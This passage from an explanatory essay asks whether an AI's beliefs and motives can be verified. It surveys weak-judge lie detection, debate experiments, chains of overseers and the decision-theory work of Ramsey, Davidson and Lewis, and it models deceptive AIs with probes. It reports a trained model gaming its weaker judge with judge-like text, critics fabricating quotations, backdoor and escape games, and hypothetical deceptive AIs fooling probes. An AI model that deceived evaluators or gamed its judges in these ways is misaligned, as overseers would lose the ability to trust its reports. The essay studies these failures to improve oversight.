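| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. The student trained by the teacher answered 71.9% of these correctly, so it was often using its own knowledge despite its teacher's mistakes. The direct translator in the vault example behaves the same way. But these students had no apparent reason to hide anything and were not much more capable than their teachers. A student that understood its teacher very well could learn to predict the teacher's mistakes, as the human simulator does.

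### Claims the judge can't check

In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a lie-detection competition in which a version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters judged much larger suspect models, with 27 to 120 billion. EleutherAI first had the judge answer the question without seeing the suspect's reply. The judge then listed the claims in the reply and decided whether the reply was honest. This method had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspects raised it only to 0.945.

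This seems to contradict an argument in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) that checking a model's outputs requires a trusted monitor at least as capable as the model. But many of the lies in the competition's development data, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, were about facts the judge could easily know.

EleutherAI ran an experiment to find out how judges were spotting false denials of knowledge. They chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma said it didn't know. The reply contained no clues, yet three judges could partly tell the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the small Qwen judge could answer the question itself predicted this even better, with an AUROC of about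 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew.

This breaks the circle when the two models know the same things, because it reveals what the suspect believes without relying on the suspect's honesty. It fails when the suspect knows more. If the suspect has found a flaw in some code that the judge can't see, the judge will conclude that the code is safe and that the suspect is being honest. EleutherAI says it is unclear how a weaker judge could help with lies that involve weighing evidence or making judgement calls. Deception by omission is also hard to catch, since there may be no false claim to check.

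An ignorant judge still breaks the circle in principle, because evaluators can believe its verdict is sincere without knowing its motives, but the verdict is useless in practice. Choosing a smaller judge makes this worse, since larger models are better at detecting lies when simply asked to.

### Mistakes in common

A judge can also have a definite opinion that is wrong in the same way as the stronger model's. Goel and colleagues built their measure of this on an older one, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong (*c*_obs) with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracy (*c*_exp):

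(*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Suppose the judge and the stronger model each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *c*_exp is 82%. If *c*_obs is 91%, the formula gives 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions. So when the stronger model is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated.

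Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation averaged 0.84, and a weaker effect remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

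Mistakes that both models share don't bring the circularity back. If both sincerely believe that flawed code is safe, the stronger model is being honest and the judge is right to classify it as honest. But here again, breaking the circle in principle doesn't make the verdict useful in practice, because the user still ships the flawed code, and with more confidence than before.

### When the judge is persuaded

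A stronger model can also persuade the judge. The judge then sincerely reports a belief that the stronger model gave it, and the check becomes circular again because evaluators need to know whether the stronger model wanted that belief to be true.

Persuasion is also harder to test for. Evaluators can measure ignorance and shared mistakes in advance on questions with known answers, but a model's persuasiveness depends partly on how hard it tries, which depends on its motive.

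Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives this some support. It reports that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, but that finding depends on having identified their beliefs correctly.

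Researchers mainly compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges more than consultancy did when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in consultancies with people to the consultant obscuring the evidence. When judges could see the same information as the debaters, the benefit of debate was smaller and less consistent, so debate may have helped partly by bringing out hidden evidence.

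In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
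| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The change for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. The result for Gemma is the most troubling, because it is the smallest model and so the easiest to trust on grounds of inability. Given a much stronger model's arguments for both sides, it did no better than chance. People improved, but only to 57.6%.

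Human judges' accuracy rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined their votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Adding more AI judges didn't help, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%).

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic is useful when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what it says. The experiments covered five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In the three pairs that met both conditions, a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often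 summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding makes sense because a judge that can check an argument has less need to trust whoever made it.

Making the models cooperate might help weak judges more than making them debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having two models work through their disagreement step by step beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones. Cooperation also makes it easier for two deceptive models to agree on a false answer.

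### Training against a weak judge

Persuasion becomes a bigger problem when developers use the judge's verdicts as rewards. Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. The model learned to include text written as if by the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

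Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic as well. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more important because developers wouldn't have the correct answers in a real application and so might not notice a decline.

Critics can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. Letting the first model reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, but Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

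### A chain of judges

If the gap between judge and suspect is too large, evaluators could try to cross it in steps. A weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work in four games between a "guard" and an opponent trying to get past it. They scored each model's skill in each role with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the guard's rating is *E*_G and its opponent's is *E*_H, the guard's chance of winning is

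1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

They then estimated how these skills grow with general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. A 400-point gap on that ranking means people should prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. The table shows the estimated success rates for a gap of this size, using the best number of steps.

| Game | The guard's task | Success rate |
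|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge that guessed would be right half the time. The figures are also rough, because Engels and colleagues extrapolated them from simple games in which the models were prompted to misbehave. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden.

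Every step in the chain has to succeed, and five steps that each work 95% of the time all work only 77% of the time. Inability to deceive is a reason to trust only the model at the bottom of the chain. Evaluators trust a model capable of strategic deception because a weaker model approved it, and a good enough deceiver would get that approval too.

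## How did philosophers and decision theorists measure belief and desire together?

People regularly work out what others believe and want, usually without a trusted judge to help them. In the twentieth century, philosophers and decision theorists tried to explain how this is possible. Some devised ways to measure a person's beliefs and desires together, using only that person's choices.

### The gardener who expects rain

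The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that believing something largely means being disposed to behave in certain ways. In his example, a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. If this form of behaviourism were right, an observer could infer people's beliefs directly from their behaviour.

Peter Geach objected in 1957 that expecting rain leads to this behaviour only in a gardener who wants the garden to do well. Place quotes his counterexamples in *Ryle's Behaviorism*. A disgruntled servant who expected the same rain but wanted to ruin the garden would act differently. Samuel Johnson did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter, and may have stood bareheaded because he expected a shower. Nobody unaware of the penance would have taken this as a sign that he expected rain.

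Others extended Geach's point to desires. An observer who knows that the gardener wants healthy seedlings still can't predict whether he will water them without knowing whether he expects rain.

Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, tried to repair the behaviourist's definition and showed that each repair brings in another belief or desire. Suppose we say that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station if he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy and missing her would disrupt. He might meet her but take her for a stranger, so we must add that he recognises her. He might think the railway station is the bus terminal and be surprised to meet her there, so we must also add where he believes he is. And if he doesn't much care about his aunt, missing her may not disturb him at all, so we must include his desires too.

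Belief and desire can be defined together without circularity. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser explains a technique that David Lewis applied to mental states in 1972. Suppose a gardener has two internal states, *x* and *y*. Dark clouds tend to cause *x*, seeing his seedlings thrive tends to satisfy *y*, and together *x* and *y* tend to make him leave the watering can in the shed. He expects rain if he is in state *x*, and he wants his seedlings to thrive if he is in state *y*. This defines the belief and the desire by what they do together, without mentioning either by name. Schlosser argues that even behaviourists can use this technique. But an observer still has to find out whether a particular gardener is in state *x*.

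Place points out that scientists often deal with pairs of hidden properties like this. The current in a wire depends on the voltage across it and its resistance, so a current of 2 amps could come from 12 volts and 6 ohms or from 24 volts and 12 ohms. An electrician can find the resistance by connecting a battery of known voltage. To separate belief from desire in the same way, an observer needs one belief or desire whose strength is known.

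### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926) shows how to measure belief and desire together. Suppose we want to know how likely Ada thinks rain is tomorrow. We can offer her prizes, such as a concert ticket, but we don't yet know how much she wants any of them.

We start with a proposition that she cares nothing about in itself, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". How a coin lands will usually do. We then offer her a choice between two gambles: the ticket if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the reverse. Let *c* be her degree of belief in heads, *t* the value she puts on the ticket and *n* the value of getting nothing. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, then

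*ct* + (1 − *c*)*n* = *cn* + (1 − *c*)*t*,

which simplifies to

(2*c* − 1)(*t* − *n*) = 0.

She would rather have the ticket than nothing, so *t* − *n* isn't zero, and *c* must be 1/2. We have measured a belief without knowing how much she wants the ticket.

Next we use the coin to measure her desires. We can set the value of getting nothing at 0 and the value of the ticket at 10, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If she finds a free dinner exactly as good as "the ticket if heads, nothing if tails", the dinner is worth 5. A prize as good as an even chance of the dinner or the ticket is worth 7.5. We can keep halving the gaps to place any prize as precisely as her preferences allow. Suppose a certain book comes out at 7.

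Now we can measure her belief about rain. We offer her the ticket if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and she finds this exactly as good as getting the book for certain. If *r* is her degree of belief in rain, then

10*r* + 0(1 − *r*) = 7,

so *r* is 0.7. In general, her degree of belief is the value of the sure prize minus the value of the worse outcome, divided by the difference between the better outcome and the worse one. The choice of scale makes no difference. If we had set nothing at 30 and the ticket at 50, the book would have been worth 44, and (44 − 30)/(50 − 30) is also 0.7.

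Ada may also care about the rain, and a concert in the rain may be a poor prize. Ramsey therefore treated outcomes as whole possible worlds. The outcome worth 10 must be rain and a prize together, valued as she values the combination. This protects against the rescaling of probabilities and utilities, which relies on letting a prize's value vary from one state to another.

The coin has to be neutral for the same reason. Suppose Ada thought that heads had a chance of only 1/3, but considered heads lucky and would enjoy any prize twice as much after it. She would still have no preference between the two opening gambles, and we would wrongly conclude that she thought heads and tails equally likely. Whether she cares about the coin is a fact about her desires, so Ramsey begins with an assumption about desire, though a fairly modest one. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new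 theorem intended to do without it.

### Preferences without gambles

Some of the gambles Ramsey's method requires are hard to take seriously. To measure how bad Ada thinks a war would be, we might have to offer her a gamble in which a coin toss starts one. If she came to believe that a coin toss could start a war, she would probably have to change many of her other beliefs too.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such offers in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Jeffrey considered how welcome it would be to learn that various things are true. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, the news that one of them is true is worth the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

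*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Suppose Ada has won a holiday. Learning that it is in Rome would be worth 10 to her, and learning that it is in Oslo would be worth 0. If learning only that it is in one of the two cities would be worth 7, she must think the odds are 7 to 3 in favor of Rome.

We can also compare probabilities without starting from any numbers. Suppose Ada would welcome Rome and Venice equally, and Oslo less. We ask whether she would rather hear "Rome or Oslo" or "Venice or Oslo". If she has no preference, she must think Rome and Venice equally likely, because if she thought Rome likelier, "Rome or Oslo" would be better news to her.

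Probabilities are harder to compare when the pieces of news are not equally welcome, and Jeffrey's method can then give more than one answer. Suppose Ada will be either promoted or transferred. Two sets of numbers fit her preferences equally well.

| Interpretation | Probability of promotion | Value of promotion | Probability of transfer | Value of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
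| Promotion likely | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | −2 |

We get the lower row from the upper one by multiplying each probability by 1 + *V*/2 and dividing each value by the same number. If we split the two possibilities into finer ones, such as a promotion with or without a pay rise, and change all the numbers in this way, every comparison between pieces of news stays the same. Giving Ada new evidence doesn't let us tell the two interpretations apart either, because both imply the same preferences after she learns it.

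This closely resembles the rescaling that Ramsey meant his whole worlds to prevent, but it is more restricted because the factor now depends on how welcome the news is. It disappears if there is no limit to how good or how bad news can be. Otherwise, an observer who doesn't use gambles needs some other reason to prefer one row to the other.

### Adding meaning

Ramsey and Jeffrey both assumed that the person understands the offers as the observer does. Donald Davidson came to doubt that anyone was entitled to assume this. If Ada speaks an unknown language, we can't tell which gamble she has accepted until we know what her words mean. Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson* traces his approach partly to the work on decision theory he began at Stanford University in the 1950s.

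Interpreting speech adds a third unknown, meaning, to belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that an interpreter can't work out what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or work out the beliefs without knowing what the sentences mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson called a speaker's holding a sentence true the "vector of two forces", which are what the sentence means and what the speaker believes about the world.

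Davidson started from a thought experiment by W. V. O. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a stranger whose language nobody else knows says "Gavagai!" His remark could mean "There is a rabbit", which he believes, or it could mean "There is a fox", because he has mistaken the rabbit for one.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly logically consistent and that, in simple cases like this one, he believes what she would believe in his place. She therefore provisionally takes "Gavagai!" to be about a rabbit. She then tries this translation on other things he says, uses the results to correct her view of his beliefs, uses the corrected view to revise the translation, and repeats the process until further changes no longer help.

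She can't work out his beliefs one at a time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought that no single remark or choice can establish a belief, because we make sense of each belief by how it fits with the person's other beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears.

According to Lepore and Ludwig, Davidson defended the principle of charity by arguing that interpretation must be possible, so whatever principles it requires are justified. The alternative is to find the speaker unintelligible. That is a good reason to begin with charity, but it leaves open whether a particular speaker deserves it. Davidson also made the stronger claim that a creature without largely coherent beliefs wouldn't have beliefs at all, so there would be no beliefs for the interpreter to get wrong.

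From 1980 onwards, Davidson included desire again. He now took as evidence which of two sentences a person would rather have true, even if the interpreter understood neither. The interpreter can treat these sentences as pieces of news in Jeffrey's sense, but to apply the formula she must know which of the speaker's words mean "not" and "or".

Davidson noticed that preferences reveal this too. If it would be good news that a sentence is true, it must be bad news that it is false, because the two have to average out to no news. A word that reliably turns welcome sentences into unwelcome ones, and vice versa, is therefore a candidate for "not". Davidson looked instead for a word meaning "not both", since logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of it.

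Once the interpreter has identified the speaker's logical words, she can use Jeffrey's method to find his degrees of belief and desire for each sentence, but she still doesn't know what most of the sentences are about. To find out, she looks for things in his surroundings that change his degree of belief. If his belief in "Gavagai" is usually 0.05 but jumps to 0.95 whenever a rabbit appears, she applies charity and concludes that the sentence is about rabbits. Through these steps she learns what the sentence means, how strongly he believes it and how much he wants it to be true.

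### How charitable to be

An instruction to interpret people's beliefs as true can give silly results if taken literally. Richard Grandy described an example in 1973. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him isn't a philosopher, and his martini glass contains water. But a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul right would say that he was talking about the man in the garden. Paul much more likely made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him.

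Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which we assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world much as ours are. The glass would have fooled us, so we should expect it to fool Paul too.

The difference from Davidson is smaller than it may seem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Davidson's talk of maximising agreement was misleading, because his interpreter will attribute a false belief to someone whenever the interpreter's knowledge of that person makes doing so more reasonable.

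Lewis's 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation* made a similar change to charity and extended it to desires. An interpreter should assume that the subject, Karl, believes and wants what someone with his history and evidence ought to believe and want. These beliefs and desires should also give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis preferred to settle them before turning to Karl's language, whereas Davidson, in his earlier work, began with the sentences a speaker holds true. To get from beliefs to meanings, Lewis relied on a convention of truthfulness, by which members of a community usually try to say only what is true.

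The principles of charity and humanity give an interpreter beliefs to treat as known when the speaker is unfamiliar, roughly as the coin does in Ada's case. Both work less well the more the speaker differs from the interpreter. The principle of humanity in particular would be a poor guide to a creature whose desires were unlike any human's. Lewis's version also requires an opinion about what such a creature ought to want, which is harder to justify than an opinion about what it can see.

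### What the person being measured has to do

Ramsey admitted that to rank every possible course of the world in order of someone's preference, we would need to be almighty and to persuade the person that we were. If Ada doubts that we will hand over the ticket when it rains, she will value the gamble at less than 7, and we will underestimate her belief in rain. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that we will pay up on the gamble, but trusts us to hand over a sure prize, we will estimate her belief in rain at 0.35 instead of 0.7.

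She must also be roughly coherent. Suppose she dislikes betting on the weather and marks down any such gamble by 1. We will then measure her belief in rain as 0.6 and her belief in no rain as 0.2. These should add up to 1, so we can tell that something is wrong. Ramsey thought ordinary betting an inexact test of belief, partly because people can be especially eager or reluctant to bet. His 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, drops his earlier psychological reading and treats probability as a condition for consistency in the theory that we maximise expected utility.

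Davidson found that measuring preferences can change them. He and the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith gave people the same set of choices in session after session, with enough variety to hide the repetition, and held back any payment until the end. At first, many people preferred one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. After about six sessions, these inconsistencies had nearly disappeared. The participants had received no feedback, so just being asked to choose seems to have made their preferences more consistent. An experimenter who saw only the last session might conclude that their preferences had been consistent all along.

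Deliberate deception is harder to deal with, because it need not produce any inconsistency. Ada can choose as someone with a different belief would, like the robot that hid what it believed about its button. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 but wants us to measure 0.4, she can choose any sure prize worth more than 4 over the gamble, and act as if the chance of no rain were 0.6. Her choices are then coherent, so the check that detects an honest Ada's dislike of betting on the weather doesn't detect her deception. She can disguise her desires in the same way, by choosing as if she preferred the dinner to the book.

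She loses nothing by deceiving us if the choices are hypothetical, and surprisingly little if they are real. Suppose that we pick the sure prize at random from 0 to 10 and give her whatever she chooses. She loses out only when the sure prize is between 4 and 7, which happens in 3 cases out of 10. Her average loss in those cases is 1.5, so her average loss overall is 0.45, less than a twentieth of the value of the ticket. She benefits from the deception whenever misleading us is worth more to her than that.

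A defender of Ramsey could say that we described Ada's options wrongly. When she took a sure prize worth 5, she also got the satisfaction of deceiving us. If outcomes are whole worlds, they include what we end up believing, and her choice was rational for someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.7. That defense is correct, but we would have had to know that she wanted to deceive us to describe her options correctly.

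Davidson's interpreter has a similar problem with liars. Lepore and Ludwig point out that Davidson assumed the interpreter could recognise from behaviour alone which sentences a speaker holds true. Suppose "Gavagai!" means "There's a rabbit!", but the stranger wants to keep the rabbits for himself, so he says it only when there are none about. He is lying every time, but a charitable interpreter will translate it as "No rabbits!" and think him honest. She could discover her mistake by listening to his neighbours or watching where he hunts, provided he doesn't expect her to.

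### Is there a fact left over?

Even with perfect evidence from a sincere speaker, several interpretations may fit equally well. An interpreter who assigns a different meaning to one sentence can often compensate by changing the meanings of other sentences or the beliefs attributed to the speaker. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of interpretation, and they disagree about whether there is a fact about which interpretation is correct.

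According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine concluded that there is "no fact of the matter" about what people mean, because meanings could come only from behaviour and dispositions to behave, and these don't single out one interpretation. Davidson agreed that more than one interpretation can be adequate, but he didn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same real temperature. In his view, what is real about a person's beliefs and meanings is the pattern that all the adequate interpretations share.

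Daniel Dennett held the related view that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, which an interpreter can use to predict what someone will do. Two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person and predict her behaviour about equally well, while making different mistakes. Dennett denied that there must then be some deeper fact about which of them is right.

Representational realists such as Jerry Fodor thought that one interpretation of a person could be correct even if her behaviour could never show which. Fodor held that believing something means having a sentence-like representation of it in the head that plays a certain role. If two interpretations disagree about which representations she has, at most one of them is correct. But the realist has to explain what makes a brain state represent rabbits rather than something that always accompanies rabbits. If the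 explanation relies on how the state guides behaviour, the realist faces the same choice between interpretations again.

The comparison with thermometers is convincing when we can translate one interpretation into the other without changing anything we care about, as with the zero point of Ada's scale. It is less convincing for her belief about her promotion, because a person who thinks the chance is even seems to differ from one who thinks it is 3/4, even if they would always prefer the same news. On Davidson's view, the two rows of the table could be two scales for one pattern, but a realist will want to know which degree of belief she really has.

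Other evidence may make that dispute unnecessary. If Ada has been told that a fair coin will decide the matter, only the first row gives her the belief her evidence supports, so the principle of humanity favours that row. Lewis expected that constraints would generally decide between interpretations in this way. He wrote that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but seriously different interpretations, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and offered no proof.

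Whether someone is deceiving us doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. If Ada is pretending to think rain unlikely, she will carry an umbrella when she believes we have stopped watching, whereas if she is sincere, she will leave it at home. Even Quine could agree that one of these interpretations is wrong, because they predict different behavior.

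## Can an AI's beliefs and motives be verified jointly?

Ramsey and Davidson found ways to measure beliefs and desires together, but both methods assume that the subject is sincere. An evaluator can drop this assumption by treating insincerity as another hypothesis. She lists combinations of belief and motive, including deceptive ones, and gives each a probability. Then she checks how well each combination predicts what the AI said, what it did, and what a probe read from its activations. She doesn't have to settle either the belief or the motive first.

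### Watching a student look for lunch

Psychologists have worked out this kind of inference in detail for simple scenes. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. A Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican truck could come. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

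| Favourite food | What he expected in the far spot | Would he walk past the Korean truck? | Would he turn back at the Lebanese truck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Anything | No | – |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | Yes | No |
| Mexican, then Korean | Lebanese or nothing | No | – |
| Mexican, then Korean | Mexican | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row fits the whole walk. The 16 people who watched it mostly agreed that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck. They inferred both a desire for something that was not in the scene and a false belief about where it was.

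Baker and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference. Let *B*₀ be the student's belief at the start, *B*₁ his belief after looking around, *D* his desires, *P* what he sees, *S* the real situation and *A* his action. For a single action, the probability of a whole combination is proportional to

Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*).

The last factor is how plausible that combination of belief and desires was before he moved. The others are the chance that he would see what he saw from where he stood, that seeing it would change his belief in this way, and that someone with that belief and those desires would act as he did. Each step takes a little effort, so a detour is evidence that he expected to find something he wanted enough to justify the extra walking. The model allows for mistakes by making better actions more likely but not certain.

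In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a model derived from this one on harder puzzles. A player in a maze had to find keys hidden in boxes, unlock doors and reach one of four gems. Nobody told the participants which gem the player wanted or where it thought the keys were. Some participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and about 200 others rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true, across 20 mazes.

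In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and heads back towards box 3. People at first thought the player believed box 3 was empty, but they dropped that idea when it turned back. They were slower to drop the idea that it had believed this at the start, because it might have changed its mind or might only have thought box 2 was the better choice.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
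|---|---|
| Infers goals and beliefs together | 0.76 |
| Assumes the player heads straight for its goal without planning to fetch keys | 0.40 |
| Assumes the player already knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, with its best prompt | 0.52 |

Ying and colleagues tuned some of the model's settings to these same ratings, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the drop from 0.76 to 0.10 is large, and it comes from removing the possibility of a false belief. An evaluator who assumes that an AI knows the true situation makes the same mistake.

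These experiments measure how well the models agree with human observers. They don't show that the observers were right, and an animated triangle has no beliefs to check their judgments against. The models also assume that the agent plans sensibly, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's "normative assumptions". The student in Baker and colleagues' model doesn't think about who is watching him, but a deceptive AI would, so an evaluator has to add hypotheses in which the AI chooses its actions partly to influence her.

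In practice, Ying and colleagues' method also doesn't scale readily to large sets of beliefs, as they acknowledge. They represented a belief by dividing three units of confidence among the possible arrangements of keys, which gives 220 possible beliefs for 10 arrangements and 171,700 for 100. The model has to combine each belief with every goal. An evaluator of a language model would have to pick a few hypotheses that matter and could easily leave out the true one.

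### Adding a probe to the report

In the code reviewer example, the evaluator has to consider only a few hypotheses. After the AI says "this code is safe", three cases are equally likely, and the AI is deceptive in two of them. Suppose the evaluator now uses a probe that reads the AI's belief correctly 90% of the time, whatever the AI's motive. She multiplies each case's probability by the chance of getting the probe's reading in that case, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

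| Case | After the AI says "safe" | If the probe reads "believes flawed" | If the probe reads "believes safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, believes the code is safe | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Deceptive, believes the code is safe | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Deceptive, believes the code is flawed | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

A reading of "believes flawed" raises the probability that the AI is deceptive from 2/3 to 0.91. A reading of "believes safe" lowers the chance that this statement is a lie to 0.05, but it raises the probability that the AI is honest only to 0.47. An honest AI and a deceptive one that both believe the code is safe will say the same thing and produce the same readings.

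A second probe helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two probes err independently and both return "believes flawed", the probability of a lie rises to 0.98. If the second probe always agrees with the first, perhaps because researchers trained both on the same faulty labels, the probability stays at 0.82. The AI's reports and a probe can also share errors. If researchers label the probe's training examples using the AI's own answers to neutral questions, an AI that lies in those answers also corrupts the probe, and agreement between the reports and the probe provides very little evidence that either is correct.

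The worst failure of this kind is a probe that stops working on deceptive AIs. Suppose it reads "believes safe" 90% of the time for a deceptive AI, whatever the AI believes. The reading is then equally likely in all three cases, so the probability of honesty stays at 1/3. An evaluator who didn't know this would still calculate a 0.47 probability of honesty and a 0.05 probability of a lie, when both were 1/3.

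Adding more independent probes that read "believes safe" cannot raise the probability of honesty above 1/2, the figure for a perfect probe. To raise it further, the evaluator needs a situation in which the two motives lead to different behaviour.

### Changing the information or the incentive

She can create one by giving the AI a second piece of code in which she has planted a flaw. Suppose the AI notices the flaw 90% of the time. An honest AI says "flawed" whenever it notices the flaw, while the deceptive AI always says "safe". If the AI says "safe", the probability that it is honest falls from 0.47 to 0.08. If it says "flawed", it must be honest, provided the only alternative is an AI that never says "flawed".

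This changes the AI's information but not its motive. She can also keep the code the same and change what the AI stands to gain by approving it. If she combines the two designs and watches what the AI does as well as what it says, she can distinguish several explanations that look alike in any single test. The table shows what to expect under each explanation when the code has a planted flaw and the AI can choose whether to run it on files it needs.

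| Explanation | Says, without an incentive | Says, with an incentive | Runs it on its own files, with an incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It notices the flaw and is honest | "Flawed" | "Flawed" | No |
| It lies for the incentive | "Flawed" | "Safe" | No |
| The incentive changes its belief | "Flawed" | "Safe" | Yes |
| It always hides flaws | "Safe" | "Safe" | No |
| It never notices the flaw | "Safe" | "Safe" | Yes |

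All five rows differ, but no single column is enough to distinguish them all. The test of asking twice uses only the two columns of statements, so it can't distinguish a lie from a changed belief.

In practice, neither changing an AI's incentives nor changing its information perfectly separates its motives from its beliefs. An AI learns about an incentive by reading about it, so the incentive is also information. New information can also change a motive, since a few lines in a prompt may give a language model a different role. If an evaluator doubts that the AI wants to protect its files, she should give some probability to an AI that doesn't care about them, which will weaken all her conclusions.

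### Finding beliefs from repeated choices

Economists face a similar problem when they study discrimination. A hiring manager may turn down applicants from a minority because he thinks they are less qualified, or because he doesn't want to work with them. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* explains how the economist Jay Lu proposes to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the firm starts testing applicants. The test scores change what the manager believes about each applicant, but not whom he would like to work with, so the effect on his hiring depends on which explanation is right. Similarly, comparing a doctor's prescriptions before and after she gets better diagnostic equipment might show whether she prescribes a drug because she thinks it works or because the manufacturer pays her.

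Lu (2019) turned this idea into a theorem in *Bayesian Identification*. If an observer knows how often an agent makes each choice under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other, the observer can recover both the agent's beliefs and its utilities, even if the utilities vary from state to state. One level is enough if the observer already knows how the information relates to the truth.

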